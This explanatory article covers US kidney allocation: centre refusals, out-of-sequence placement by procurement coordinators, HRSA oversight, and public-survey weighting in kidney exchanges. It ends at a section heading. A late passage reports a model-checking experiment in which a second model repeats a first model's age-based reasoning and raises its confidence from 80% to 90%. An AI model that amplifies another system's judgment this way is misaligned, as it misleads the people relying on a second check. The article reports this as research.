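The country has 55 organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and look for hospitals to take them. Once the match run is ready, an organisation's coordinators send electronic notifications for the patients at the top of the list, often to several centres in quick succession. For each patient, the centre answers yes, no or "provisional yes", which lets it delay a final decision until one is required.

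A centre that declines a kidney picks a reason from a list of codes. Husain, King and colleagues (2019) point out in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* that the centre does not have to tell the patient about the offer or why it declined.

KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026) describes how much it can matter for a patient to know how hospitals differ in the organs they refuse. Katherine Screws lost her small intestine in a car crash, and her hospital predicted a transplant in about six months. Much later, staff at a procurement organisation showed her these differences. She moved to a hospital across the country and had a transplant within weeks, three years after the crash. Intestine transplants are rare, but the report also mentions a large study of kidney patients, which found that the speed of getting a transplant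 differed roughly 16-fold between centres.

Under the rules, a centre is supposed to judge each offer for the named patient alone, and a surgeon has no official power to redirect an organ. But a centre with five patients near the top of the list can in effect direct a kidney to the fifth by declining it for the first four. This is easiest where one centre dominates an area. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* explains that such a centre has complete discretion over which of its patients gets the kidney.

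Researchers call this "list diving". Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, looked for it in match runs from 2015 to 2018. The records do not show whether a refusal was medically necessary, so the researchers relied on timing. They identified cases in which a centre had already chosen a lower-ranked patient when it responded for at least four higher-ranked patients at the same moment, without taking the kidney for any of them. The patients who benefited had waited an average of 2.20 years, compared with 2.64 for other recipients.

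Centres might have good reason to skip patients, for example if those patients were healthy enough to wait for a better kidney and the recipient was not. In that case one would expect somebody to live longer, but the study found no significant overall gain in survival for the recipients, and none from the extra wait for skipped patients who later had a transplant. Its main measure was survival one year after the operation, so it could have missed a benefit that takes longer to appear. Skipped patients had also waited longer for a first offer (1.64 years against 1.37), but patients who spend longer on the list have more chances to be skipped.

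### What happened to patients after a refusal

Husain and colleagues followed 280,041 adults who had received at least one kidney offer between 2008 and 2015. They counted only offers of kidneys that surgeons eventually transplanted, so every kidney a centre refused was good enough for someone lower on the list. By the end of 2015, 9% of the patients had died waiting and another 21% had left the list without a transplant. The patients who died had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for those who got a kidney from a deceased donor.

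These numbers are uncomfortably close, but they don't show that the refusals caused the deaths. The patients who died were older and sicker, and 59% of them had diabetes, compared with 36% of those who got a deceased donor's kidney. Surgeons may sometimes have been right to judge a kidney too risky for them. But centres gave a patient-related reason for under 3% of refusals. They cited the quality of the organ or donor for 93% of all refusals, and for 87% of refusals among the best tenth of kidneys.

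Among patients who died waiting, the median number of offers also varied by state, from 3.5 to 30. Patients in states with more offers before death had higher odds of dying on the list. Some of this association would appear even if every refusal were justified, because patients who wait longer receive more offers and are also more likely to die while waiting.

Heart transplant centres show a similar pattern. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, a review, describes a study of 9,628 candidates in which centres accepted from 12% to 62% of offers for their top-ranked patients. Each 10% increase in a centre's acceptance rate went with a 27% lower death rate on its waiting list, and patients did no worse in the five years after the operation. Centres that accept more hearts may be better in other ways too, so a cautious centre could not count on the same improvement from accepting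 more offers.

Part of the caution probably comes from how regulators grade centres. The American Society of Nephrology says that most kidney programmes have one-year survival rates above 90% for both patients and transplanted kidneys, and are held to extremely high standards. A riskier kidney might be much better for a patient than more years on dialysis and still hurt the centre's results. The society also complains that there is no systematic effort to find out what patients want. Centres are allowed to decline kidneys to protect patients, but they also have their own interest in the decision.

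### Refusals made in advance

Since 2022, centres have been able to use offer filters. A centre specifies a combination of donor characteristics, and the software bypasses that centre's patients whenever a donor fits it. The network also developed default filters, which a model generates from each centre's record of accepting and declining kidneys. It has since extended this work to other organs.

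Suppose a centre has always refused kidneys from donors over 60 who had high blood pressure and died more than 300 miles away. A default filter might then exclude all such kidneys. A 68-year-old who joins the list next year might take one to avoid three more years on dialysis. Unless the centre makes an exception, that patient will never get the offer, and no surgeon will have considered whether to accept it.

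Filters save time, which matters because a kidney deteriorates while coordinators wait for replies. A filter is also easier for a centre to review than hundreds of separate refusals. But the model predicts the centre's own past decisions, and it can do that accurately even if no one has checked whether the refusals were good for patients. If a centre refused too many kidneys because it worried about its grades, a filter based on those decisions will also exclude too many.

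In UNOS's *OPTN Board approves measures to improve kidney offer acceptance process*, the Board's president at the time, Jerry McCauley, says that every centre is responsible for deciding which donor organs are acceptable for its patients. That makes the centre accountable for its filter, even if a model produced the first version. But this accountability will not mean much unless someone at the centre regularly checks what the filter has excluded.

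### How coordinators skip the list

Coordinators who expect a kidney to be hard to place may also stop making offers in list order and contact a centre that they think will accept it. The centre can then give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank. The coordinators enter a "bypass code" for the patients they skipped, whose centres may never learn that a kidney was available.

*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) counts these transplants from 2020 to 2024 using national registry data. The table's yearly totals are the sum of the paper's three categories. The last three columns show how far down the list coordinators had gone before they started skipping patients, and cover only donors whose other kidney went to a recipient in the normal way.

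| Year | All kidneys out of sequence | Other kidney placed in sequence | Median place where skipping began | Median centres offered the kidney by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

Kidneys placed out of sequence made up 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2024. Across all out-of-sequence kidneys, the median position on the ranked list at which skipping began went from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024.

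The number of centres that had received an offer fell much less sharply, from 14 to 10. In March 2021 the network began offering kidneys within circles of 250 nautical miles, which probably put patients from more centres near the top of the list, where those from a few local centres used to dominate. A coordinator who gave up after 28 patients in 2024 may have tried nearly as many centres as one who gave up after 393 in 2020. Even so, the rule ranks patients, and far fewer of them got an offer before the skipping began in 2024 than in 2020.

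The circles may also have encouraged skipping by slowing placement. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* lists likely causes including longer transport distances, more kidneys from high-risk donors, and centres whose stated criteria do not match what they accept.

### Two kidneys from one donor

The usual explanation for skipping is that some kidneys are so poor that most centres refuse them. This is hard to test because the records do not capture everything a surgeon would want to know about a kidney. Yu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing kidneys from the same donor. They found 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence.

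The kidney placed in sequence went to a patient at a median of ninth place on the list, so at least one centre near the top wanted a kidney from that donor. The donor's other kidney went to a patient at a median of 462nd place, travelled farther and spent about 24 hours in cold storage, compared with 19 for the first. If the aim was to find a willing centre quickly, coordinators could have tried the one that had just accepted the first kidney, but in 2024 only 15% of the second kidneys went to the same centre.

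The recipients of the two kidneys did about equally well. The risk of death was 11% lower after an out-of-sequence transplant, but the result was compatible with anything from a 25% lower risk to an 8% higher one. So the skipped kidneys were apparently not much worse than their partners, and the extra hours in storage did no obvious harm.

This is good evidence that coordinators sometimes depart from the list even when the donor's organs are wanted, but some innocent explanations remain possible. One kidney can have a damaged artery or unusual anatomy that the other lacks, and the registry doesn't record this. The out-of-sequence kidney was the right one in 58% of pairs, and surgeons tend to prefer the left because its vein is longer. A centre may also accept one kidney from a risky donor and not want to take the same risk twice.

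### Who received the kidneys

The same pairs show who gained. Yu and colleagues had no income data, but they had data on education and insurance, which are rough substitutes.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
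| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

The share of Hispanic recipients did not differ significantly. Over five years, 340 fewer Black patients received the second kidney than the first.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of skipping. A kidney that several centres have refused will go to someone further down the list even if coordinators follow it exactly, and people further down have usually waited less. A fair comparison would be with the next patient who would have accepted the kidney, but nobody knows who that was. The study also can't separate the coordinators' choice of centre from the centre's choice of patient. A coordinator might call a centre because it answers quickly, without knowing that its patients are wealthier than average.

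The kidney rule deliberately gives priority for waiting time. Once coordinators stop using the match run, waiting time no longer gives patients priority, including the time that the network restored to thousands of Black patients. No committee voted to favour people with private insurance or less time on dialysis, and a public proposal to do so probably would not have survived the comment period.

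### Whether skipping saves kidneys

Even an unfair way of placing kidneys might be worth using if it kept enough of them from being wasted. KSAT reports that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time.

Whether skipping the list is worth the unfairness depends on how hard the kidneys are to place. Suppose, as an invented example, that following the list would place 60 of 100 very hard-to-place kidneys and skipping would place 80. Skipping then produces 20 more transplants, but up to 60 patients lose a kidney they would have received. If the list would place 95 of 100 ordinary kidneys and skipping would place 97, skipping produces only two more transplants, and up to 95 patients lose their turn. Skipping now starts early, and the sooner coordinators leave the list, the more likely they are to do so with kidneys that the list would have placed.

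Deciding how many times patients can be passed over for the sake of one extra transplant is a value choice. The kidney rule never set a number for coordinators to follow, so each organisation has had to decide for itself.

The extra transplants are hard to detect. *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan* (Lynch, 2025) quotes a study by Sumit Mohan and colleagues that compared procurement organisations between 2020 and 2023. The study found no association between an organisation's increase in skipping and the change in its organ discard rate. If skipping rescued many kidneys, discard rates should have improved more at the organisations that increased it most.

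However, the organisations that skipped most might have started with harder cases. OPTN's March 2025 reply to the government cites a study in which they also handled more low-quality kidneys, and without skipping they might have thrown away even more. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* points out that the non-use of organs rose nationally while skipping rose, but donors were also getting older and sicker, so this proves little. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that skipping has obviously cut waste, but not to conclude that it saved no kidneys. Much of the evidence comes from overlapping research teams, and Mohan and Husain co-wrote several of the studies, so work by other groups would be welcome.

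### The directive and the network's defence

On 21 February 2025 HRSA ordered the network to act. The directive asked for:

- clearer policies and definitions, including what counts as an offer
- a plan to make members comply
- public information about any trials of faster placement
- a public tool that would show how often patients lost access to organs through skipping.

HRSA also rejected a possible legal defence for skipping the list. Federal regulation lets a transplant centre give an organ to a different suitable patient when it would otherwise go to waste, for instance because the intended recipient turns out to be too ill for surgery. HRSA says this exception applies only to transplant centres, not to procurement organisations.

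In the network's reply on 31 March, its Operations and Safety Committee wrote that the system was not equipped for increasingly complex donors, and that skipping patients on the list was an attempt to keep organs from going unused. The committee also complained of conflicting pressures. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) grades procurement organisations partly on how many of their organs surgeons transplant. When organisations objected that they sometimes ran out of time, CMS answered that the constraints of the allocation system did not justify failing to place a usable organ.

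This puts coordinators in a difficult position, because their organisation can lose its certification for placing too few organs and can also get into trouble for how it places them. The surgeons whose refusals cause the delay face neither penalty. The coordinators' position is a good argument for changing the rule or the grades, but it does less to justify skipping candidates before offers in list order have had much chance to succeed, or choosing a recipient without giving anyone a reason.

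The network estimated that new policies, including criteria for when skipping was acceptable, would take 19 to 36 months. It also proposed a threshold for investigating organisations that used the vague code "Other, specify" unusually often. On 10 July, Raymond Lynch, the head of HRSA's transplant branch, replied in a memo that there should be no acceptable threshold for breaking the policy. He also repeated an earlier concession that there were too many cases to review one by one, and that the network should first look for patterns in each organisation's behaviour.

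HRSA told the network to remove three pieces of work from its plan. HRSA took over the public tool itself, and it considered the work on publicising trials of faster placement moot because the trials were paused. The third was an Ethics Committee paper on skipping, which HRSA said it had already commented on elsewhere. HRSA also told the network to hold back any new policy on fast placement until the network could show how the policy would work amid such widespread non-compliance. Restoring the ordinary rule before writing exceptions to it makes some sense, but coordinators still had to decide what to do with a kidney that might soon become unusable, and setting aside the ethical analysis made them less likely to get a considered answer.

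### A definition that depends on codes

The network sent HRSA its definition of out-of-sequence allocation in June 2025, and The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reproduces the notice that announced it to members on 11 August. Under this definition, an organ is out of sequence if someone offers, accepts or transplants it in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with policy. Analysts count these cases by looking for five bypass codes, including "Other, specify", which lets staff type in their own reason.

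That code had become a problem. Yu and colleagues identified about 15.1 million skipped offers over five years. They found nearly 1.1 million of these, or 7%, only by searching the typed reasons for words such as "expedited" or "aggressive". One kidney can account for thousands of skipped offers, so 7% is not the share of transplants that staff miscoded. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined match runs from 2021 to 2023 and also found that coding practices hid some of the skipping.

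Including the code in the definition helps, but it can also count legitimate allocations as departures from the list, because staff use the same code when they run a new match and want to leave out patients whose centres have already refused the organ. The definition may also miss real departures. In one type of open offer, centres enter ordinary refusals for the patients they pass over, and Yu and colleagues could not distinguish these from real ones. Organisations also have 30 days to complete their records. The official rate therefore depends on how the people being monitored describe their own decisions.

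### Enforcement and the rates since 2025

HRSA opened a public dashboard on 27 August 2025. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that organisations skipped patients in 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024. It also reports that the dashboard showed 15.2% of allocations out of sequence in June 2025. Both figures cover every type of organ, so neither is comparable with the 22.6% for kidneys. By November, HRSA's data showed a significant decline in out-of-sequence allocations across all organs.

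OPTN's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* explains that a network committee used to review allocations every month and often asked procurement organisations for more information. HRSA interviewed the organisations, concluded that these reviews had not led to meaningful action, and replaced them with the dashboard and monthly reports on each organisation.

HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows that the new reports compare an organisation's rate of skipping with the national median, list the hospitals that receive its out-of-sequence organs and record how early it leaves the list. The sample gives a median of 18.5% for kidneys in the year to November 2025, but it describes a hypothetical organisation, and the median may be illustrative too. A hospital that receives 3% of an organisation's organs but 6% of its out-of-sequence ones would stand out, which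 is useful if anyone suspects favouritism.

The reports are weaker evidence about waste because their data leave out organs that no centre accepted, which are the ones that skipping patients on the list is supposed to save. If following the list strictly caused more kidneys to go unused, the reports could miss most of the increase. In a memo, Lynch called it critical to watch for that effect.

In April 2026 the Board heard that skipping had fallen since 2025, which suggested that oversight had already changed behaviour. OPTN's summary of the meeting gives no rate, and several parts of the reform were still in development or paused. Board members had wondered the previous November whether the improvement would last once people no longer felt watched. Procurement organisations are still under pressure. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) reports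 that CMS kept its performance grades in a rule of 3 November 2026, which should open 35 service areas to competition. CMS also dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex" organ, partly because people could not agree on one.

The network's most promising idea is a separate pathway for kidneys that are hard to place. Under the draft that OPTN described in January 2026, only kidneys that met set criteria would enter the pathway. Several centres could then consider a kidney at once within a time limit, and if more than one accepted, it would go to whichever of their patients ranked highest on the match run. This would deal with the slow replies without letting a coordinator choose the recipient. People would still have to decide which kidneys qualify, but they could do so in public and before anyone knew which patients would lose their place.

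### Reviewing the refusals

An audit of the ranking software would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases, because the match run ranked the patients as the policy required and people then gave the kidneys to someone else. A public process can settle what fairness requires and programmers can code it correctly, but the result depends on the last people to handle the offer, so somebody has to check their decisions too.

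The reforms have concentrated on coordinators, but a centre can change who gets a kidney just as effectively by refusing offers. Unlike skipping, refusals are legal, and they should remain so, because the centre may be the only one that knows a patient has an infection this week. But refusals can still be monitored. Lynch's memo cites a Medicare programme, Increasing Organ Transplant Access, that provides for tracking how often the top-ranked patients at participating centres receive the kidney first offered to them, and the reasons when they do not.

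Such monitoring could reveal a centre that refuses far more offers than its patients' health can explain, but it would not help a patient who needs to know now. Each centre could also send its patients a regular list of the offers it has declined for them, with the reasons. Many of the refusals would be sensible, and a patient who found one that wasn't could ask about it or find another hospital, as Screws did.

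## Asking the public to set the weights: the kidney exchange experiments

The kidneys discussed so far came from people who had died, but living people can donate too. A patient's relative or friend may be willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, patients in this position swap donors so that each gets a compatible kidney. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use software to choose the swaps. The software can find several sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients, so somebody has to decide which patients should get priority.

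Software designers or a committee of doctors could set the weights used to rank patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead tried deriving them from the answers of several hundred members of the public. Kidney exchange is an established practice, but they tested these weights only in simulation and advised against putting them straight into a real exchange. The closest example in official use is the American lung score, whose committee consulted the results of a public exercise before setting the weights itself.

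### Why the software needs a tie-breaker

Suppose pair 1 is a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. Pairs 2 and 3 each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. Pair 1 can swap with either of the others, but not with both, because its donor can give only one kidney. Either way, two patients get a transplant and the third keeps waiting. The standard software may pick either swap, depending on technical details of how it searches.

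Real exchanges are more complicated, because three or four pairs can also swap in a circle. Surgeons have to operate on everyone in a circle at the same time, or a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit how many pairs can take part. A donor with no patient of their own can start a chain of transplants. With so many possible combinations, no one could find the largest set of swaps in a big exchange by hand. A surgeon can check a proposed swap for medical problems, but can't tell from it which other patients an equally large set would have helped.

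Most exchanges already give some transplants more weight than others. Freedman and colleagues describe these weights as often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. The weights in American exchanges took account of antibodies, earlier donations and which hospital had registered the pair. An expert committee at UNOS chose the weights for its pilot exchange, according to The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*

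### From survey answers to weights

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to each name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependents. The researchers kept the top three attributes because support dropped sharply after that.

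They then gave each attribute two values, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from match results. Each profile gets a score *p*, and the chance that a randomly chosen respondent prefers profile *i* to profile *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The researchers used the scores that best fit all the answers, with the top score fixed at 1.

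| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | one a month | in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | five a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | one a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | five a day | in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | one a month | in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | five a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
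| 70 | five a day | in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 60% of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who hardly drinks if neither has had cancer [0.103/(0.103 + 0.070)]. If the younger patient has had cancer, the prediction falls to 34%. Age mattered most to these respondents, but drinking and cancer together could outweigh it.

The scores measure how many people would choose one patient over another, not how much more important they thought it was to save that patient. The top profile scores more than four times as much as the next one, which means that about 81% of people would choose that patient over the other. If two patients differed only in that one had waited a week longer, nearly everyone might choose the one who had waited longer, and the gap in scores would be huge even though nobody thought a week mattered much.

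### What the weights changed

The adapted software first finds the largest number of patients that any set of swaps could help. Among the sets that help that many, it then picks the one with the highest total score. A young patient can therefore never displace two older ones. In the example above, if the patient in pair 2 is 30, the patient in pair 3 is 70, and they are otherwise alike, pair 2 gets the swap.

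The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, assuming that half of all matches would fall through. The standard software matched about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. The adapted version matched the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had plenty of chances to match under either version. Respondents were in effect deciding which hard-to-match patients would keep waiting, though they thought they were saying who deserves a kidney.

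The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. Such a replacement can change which swaps are chosen. Suppose one set of swaps would help a patient with the top profile and a patient with the bottom one, while another would help two patients with the second-best profile. The first set has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total under the nearly equal ones, 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulation.

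This is fortunate, because the scores don't measure importance. But it holds only because the weights are used just to break ties. In the lung score, points for urgency are traded off directly against points for survival and distance, so their size matters a great deal. A committee that put Bradley-Terry scores into a formula like that would be treating widespread agreement as strong feeling.

### Did the public decide?

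The experiment suggests that the public, rather than designers or clinicians, might make the ethical decisions, and designers would only measure what the public thinks. This has some appeal because the public supplies the organs and, as Freedman and colleagues remark, medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging whether it matters that a patient has small children.

But the researchers had to make a good many choices of their own:

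- They mentioned age as an example in the opening question, which they admit probably raised its count.
- They dropped dependents after asking people to list attributes from memory. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans and raised the subject directly, and 12 of them thought dependents were relevant.
- They described a waiting list to the respondents, although the weights were for an exchange, where each patient brings a donor.
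- They put the number of transplants ahead of everything else. Most people would probably agree with this, but nobody asked them.
- They gave everyone the same set of scores.

The last choice can turn divided public opinion into a rigid rule. About 40% of people would prefer the older light drinker to the younger heavy drinker, but the software would break every tie between two such patients in favour of the younger one. A lottery that gave the older patient a 40% chance would reflect the division better, though it would be odd to settle a moral disagreement at random. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports Rogowski and John's objection that common ways of combining people's answers may not lead to equitable results.

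Freedman and colleagues reply that they offered a proof of concept. A real exchange would need finer categories than "30 or 70" for age and expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and it would need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers. John Dickerson, one of the researchers, told The Outline that none of them wanted to crowdsource organ allocation entirely, and that they had described "a more principled method" of combining preferences.

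This is a fair reply, but a committee still has to choose the participants, write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The survey then becomes evidence for the people who set the weights. This evidence is useful because others can ask the committee to explain itself if it departs from the public's answers.

### Prejudice, blame and prediction

The public may also give answers that a fair system should reject, especially about patients who drink. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease*, a medical review, describes an exercise in Oregon in which the public ranked 714 disorders and treatments. Liver transplants came 364th for patients whose disease had other causes and 695th for patients with alcoholic liver disease. Psychiatrists and psychologists at transplant centres took a more favourable view of transplants for these patients.

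Freedman's respondents also penalized patients more for drinking than for a history of cancer, but the survey cannot show why. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some people worried that a drinker would not look after the new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups would choose the same patient, but only the worry about the new kidney depends on a prediction that doctors could check and might find wrong.

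Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher on Freedman's team, told The Outline that researchers could find out how much fault matters to people if they had enough subjects. They would also need different questions, in which the habit makes no medical difference. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) uses results from an earlier survey with such a question. The two patients differed only in that one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use, and 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other. Most of the rest wanted to decide at random. This suggests that blame matters to many people even when the habit has no medical effect.

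Freedman and colleagues partly address prejudice by using only attributes that more people wanted to include than to exclude. This kept out race, though they acknowledge that subtler biases could remain. The rule doesn't help drinkers, since the respondents themselves put health-related behaviour on the list. Jana Schaich Borg, another of the researchers, argues that the method brings biases into the open, where people can discuss them, which is a good reason to run the survey but not to follow its results.

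The weights in the exchange simulation only broke ties, but they still nearly doubled some patients' chances relative to others'. This suggests that using blame only to break ties may be a less modest compromise than it might seem. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* (Hu and Primc, 2023) examines a proposal to do this for livers.

### Fifteen seconds for each choice

Freedman's respondents took an average of seven minutes to read the instructions and make 28 choices, which is at most 15 seconds per choice. The fastest person finished in a minute and a half. Their answers were gut reactions, or close to it, and people may answer differently when they have to explain themselves.

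In the interviews, four of the 20 people changed their minds about what mattered while they were talking, and six were unsure of their judgments. Half of the 20 used thresholds or something similar. One person thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had children, but not whether the patient had one or two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases.

A formula that simply adds up weighted attributes cannot represent some moral views. Suppose someone thinks that having any children matters more than four extra years of life, but that a second child adds nothing. This person would choose a parent of one over a childless patient who would gain four more years, but would choose a parent of one who would gain four more years over a parent of two. No single weight per child fits both choices, because the first requires a child to count for more than four years and the second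 requires a child to count for less.

Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each of the eight profiles its own score, which works only for very small sets. Six attributes with two values each would make 64 profiles and 2,016 pairs, too many for anyone to compare, so researchers would need a formula to fill in the gaps. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines a shortcut in which a computer selects the most informative questions, and finds that whether the shortcut works also depends on what the researchers assume about people's preferences.

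People also change their answers from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, gave people several sessions over up to two weeks, each with 60 choices between kidney patients, and secretly repeated six of them. The 404 people who properly completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6% to 20% of the time. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

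How much this matters depends on why people change their answers. If they are tired or distracted, the slips will partly cancel out in a large survey and may not change the order of the profiles. If they have thought of something new, their first answers measure the wrong thing, and a bigger sample won't help. Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish these causes using the choices alone, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

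People could also hear objections before they answer again. For example, the patient with polycystic kidney disease argued against favouring the young in the American kidney rule by raising a point about healthy habits and waiting time. People would not discover that point by choosing between two short profiles.

### Language models given the same choices

Some researchers have put these questions to language models, the software behind chatbots. The patients in these studies are imaginary, but real doctors and patients already consult such models about medical decisions.

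Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave Freedman's 28 pairs to models from 2024 and 2025, with 30 runs for each model. All the models matched the human ranking on the two highest and two lowest profiles. Among the profiles in between, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, the reverse of the human order. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other characteristics.

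The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In a separate set of 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, the models seldom took it. A committee that used a model instead of a survey would see far less disagreement than exists among people.

Further training on 3,960 human choices raised one model's accuracy in predicting people's decisions from 58% to 77%. But a decision tree, a far simpler method that follows a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data, and a committee can read a small decision tree.

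In 2026, Hosseini and colleagues got very different results from newer models. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations on the two patients who differed only in a harmful habit. Most configurations left the choice to chance nearly every time. Configurations that reasoned at length before answering picked the patient without the habit in 9% of cases, and the others in 25%. The models rated patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 against people's 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against people's 3.9.

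Hosseini and colleagues think the models in the earlier study rarely chose a coin flip because the patients in it differed in other ways too. They reworded the random option and got the same result, so the phrase "flip a coin" was not the cause. The models had also changed between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference.

Many ethicists share the newer models' view, but a hospital would have trouble saying who had chosen it. One model, Llama 4 Scout, almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, so a hospital that consulted a model could change its policy on drinkers just by changing supplier. A doctor who agreed with a model's assessment that a patient was responsible for their illness might also wrongly assume that the model's choice of recipient would match the doctor's.

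Asking another model to check the answer may not help much. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose among three kidney patients aged 50, 80 and 90. It assigned an 80% probability to the 50-year-old because younger patients generally live longer after a transplant. A second model, in the role of analyst, repeated much of the same reasoning and raised the figure to 90%.

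### What people think of AI in liver allocation

Whether the public would accept a computer's decision is a separate question from whose values it should apply. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* reports a survey of 172 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 69% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. About 73% disagreed that this use of AI would make them less likely to donate their organs. Only 10.5% agreed, but even a 10% fall in donations would lead to many more deaths.

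The paper's definition of AI includes formulas with fixed rules, so the British liver score already counts as AI. More ambitious tools are mostly still at the research stage. *Beyond generic principles*, an article on the ethics of AI in transplantation, reports that machine-learning models predict outcomes better than the standard scores, but that the work of building them into properly governed allocation systems is "substantially incomplete". The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* found that more than half of the models it covered used data from a single centre.

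In the survey, 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. Most also expected AI to be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than humans, so an override would bring back some of the bias they hoped to avoid. But 73% thought AI was less likely than humans to notice what is special about a case. Their answers make sense together if they wanted the override for unusual patients.

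British surgeons have no such power over a liver offered to a named patient. A committee that had it would also need to be required to give reasons, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was correcting the score or doing someone a favour.

Respondents split over where the AI should get its values. About 41% wanted it to learn from past human decisions, 35% wanted people to program in specific aims, and the rest were neutral. Learning from past decisions avoids an argument about weights, but it also copies old mistakes. For example, a model trained on American kidney placements from 2024 would learn to skip patients on the waiting list.

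### Predicting who will take their medicine

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to the survey's questions about predictions of patients' behaviour. More than three-quarters of respondents would also give priority to patients likely to take their medication or to drink less in future. Only about a quarter would do so for patients less likely to commit crimes. This is some evidence against the fear that the public would use organs to reward good citizens.

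In an experiment in the survey, all respondents read about a patient who was twice as likely as another to reject a new liver. Half read that the cause was the patient's immune system, and 92% of them agreed that the other patient should come first. The rest read that the patient was less likely to take anti-rejection drugs, and 70% of them agreed.

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that the two cases deserve the same treatment. They accept that it is hard to justify blaming people for things they haven't done yet, and argue from benefit instead. If a scarce liver should go where it will do the most good, it shouldn't matter whether biology or behaviour would cause it to fail. They add that either kind of prediction can disadvantage ethnic minorities, so discrimination is not an objection specific to predicting behaviour.

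On accuracy, they cite an early model that predicts harmful drinking after a transplant. It scores 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, close to the 0.7 of the blood-test score that many countries use to rank liver patients by urgency. That comparison is reasonable, but the people in the experiment had read that the prediction was right 90% of the time, so they were supporting a much more accurate tool than this one.

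The two cases also differ in what a hospital can do about them. A hospital may be able to help someone take their pills, with reminders, simpler prescriptions or a weekly call from a nurse. It should try this before moving the patient down the list. Survey respondents could say only whether the other patient should come first, so they could not choose to help.

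## Do clinicians catch a tool's mistakes? Experiments on human review

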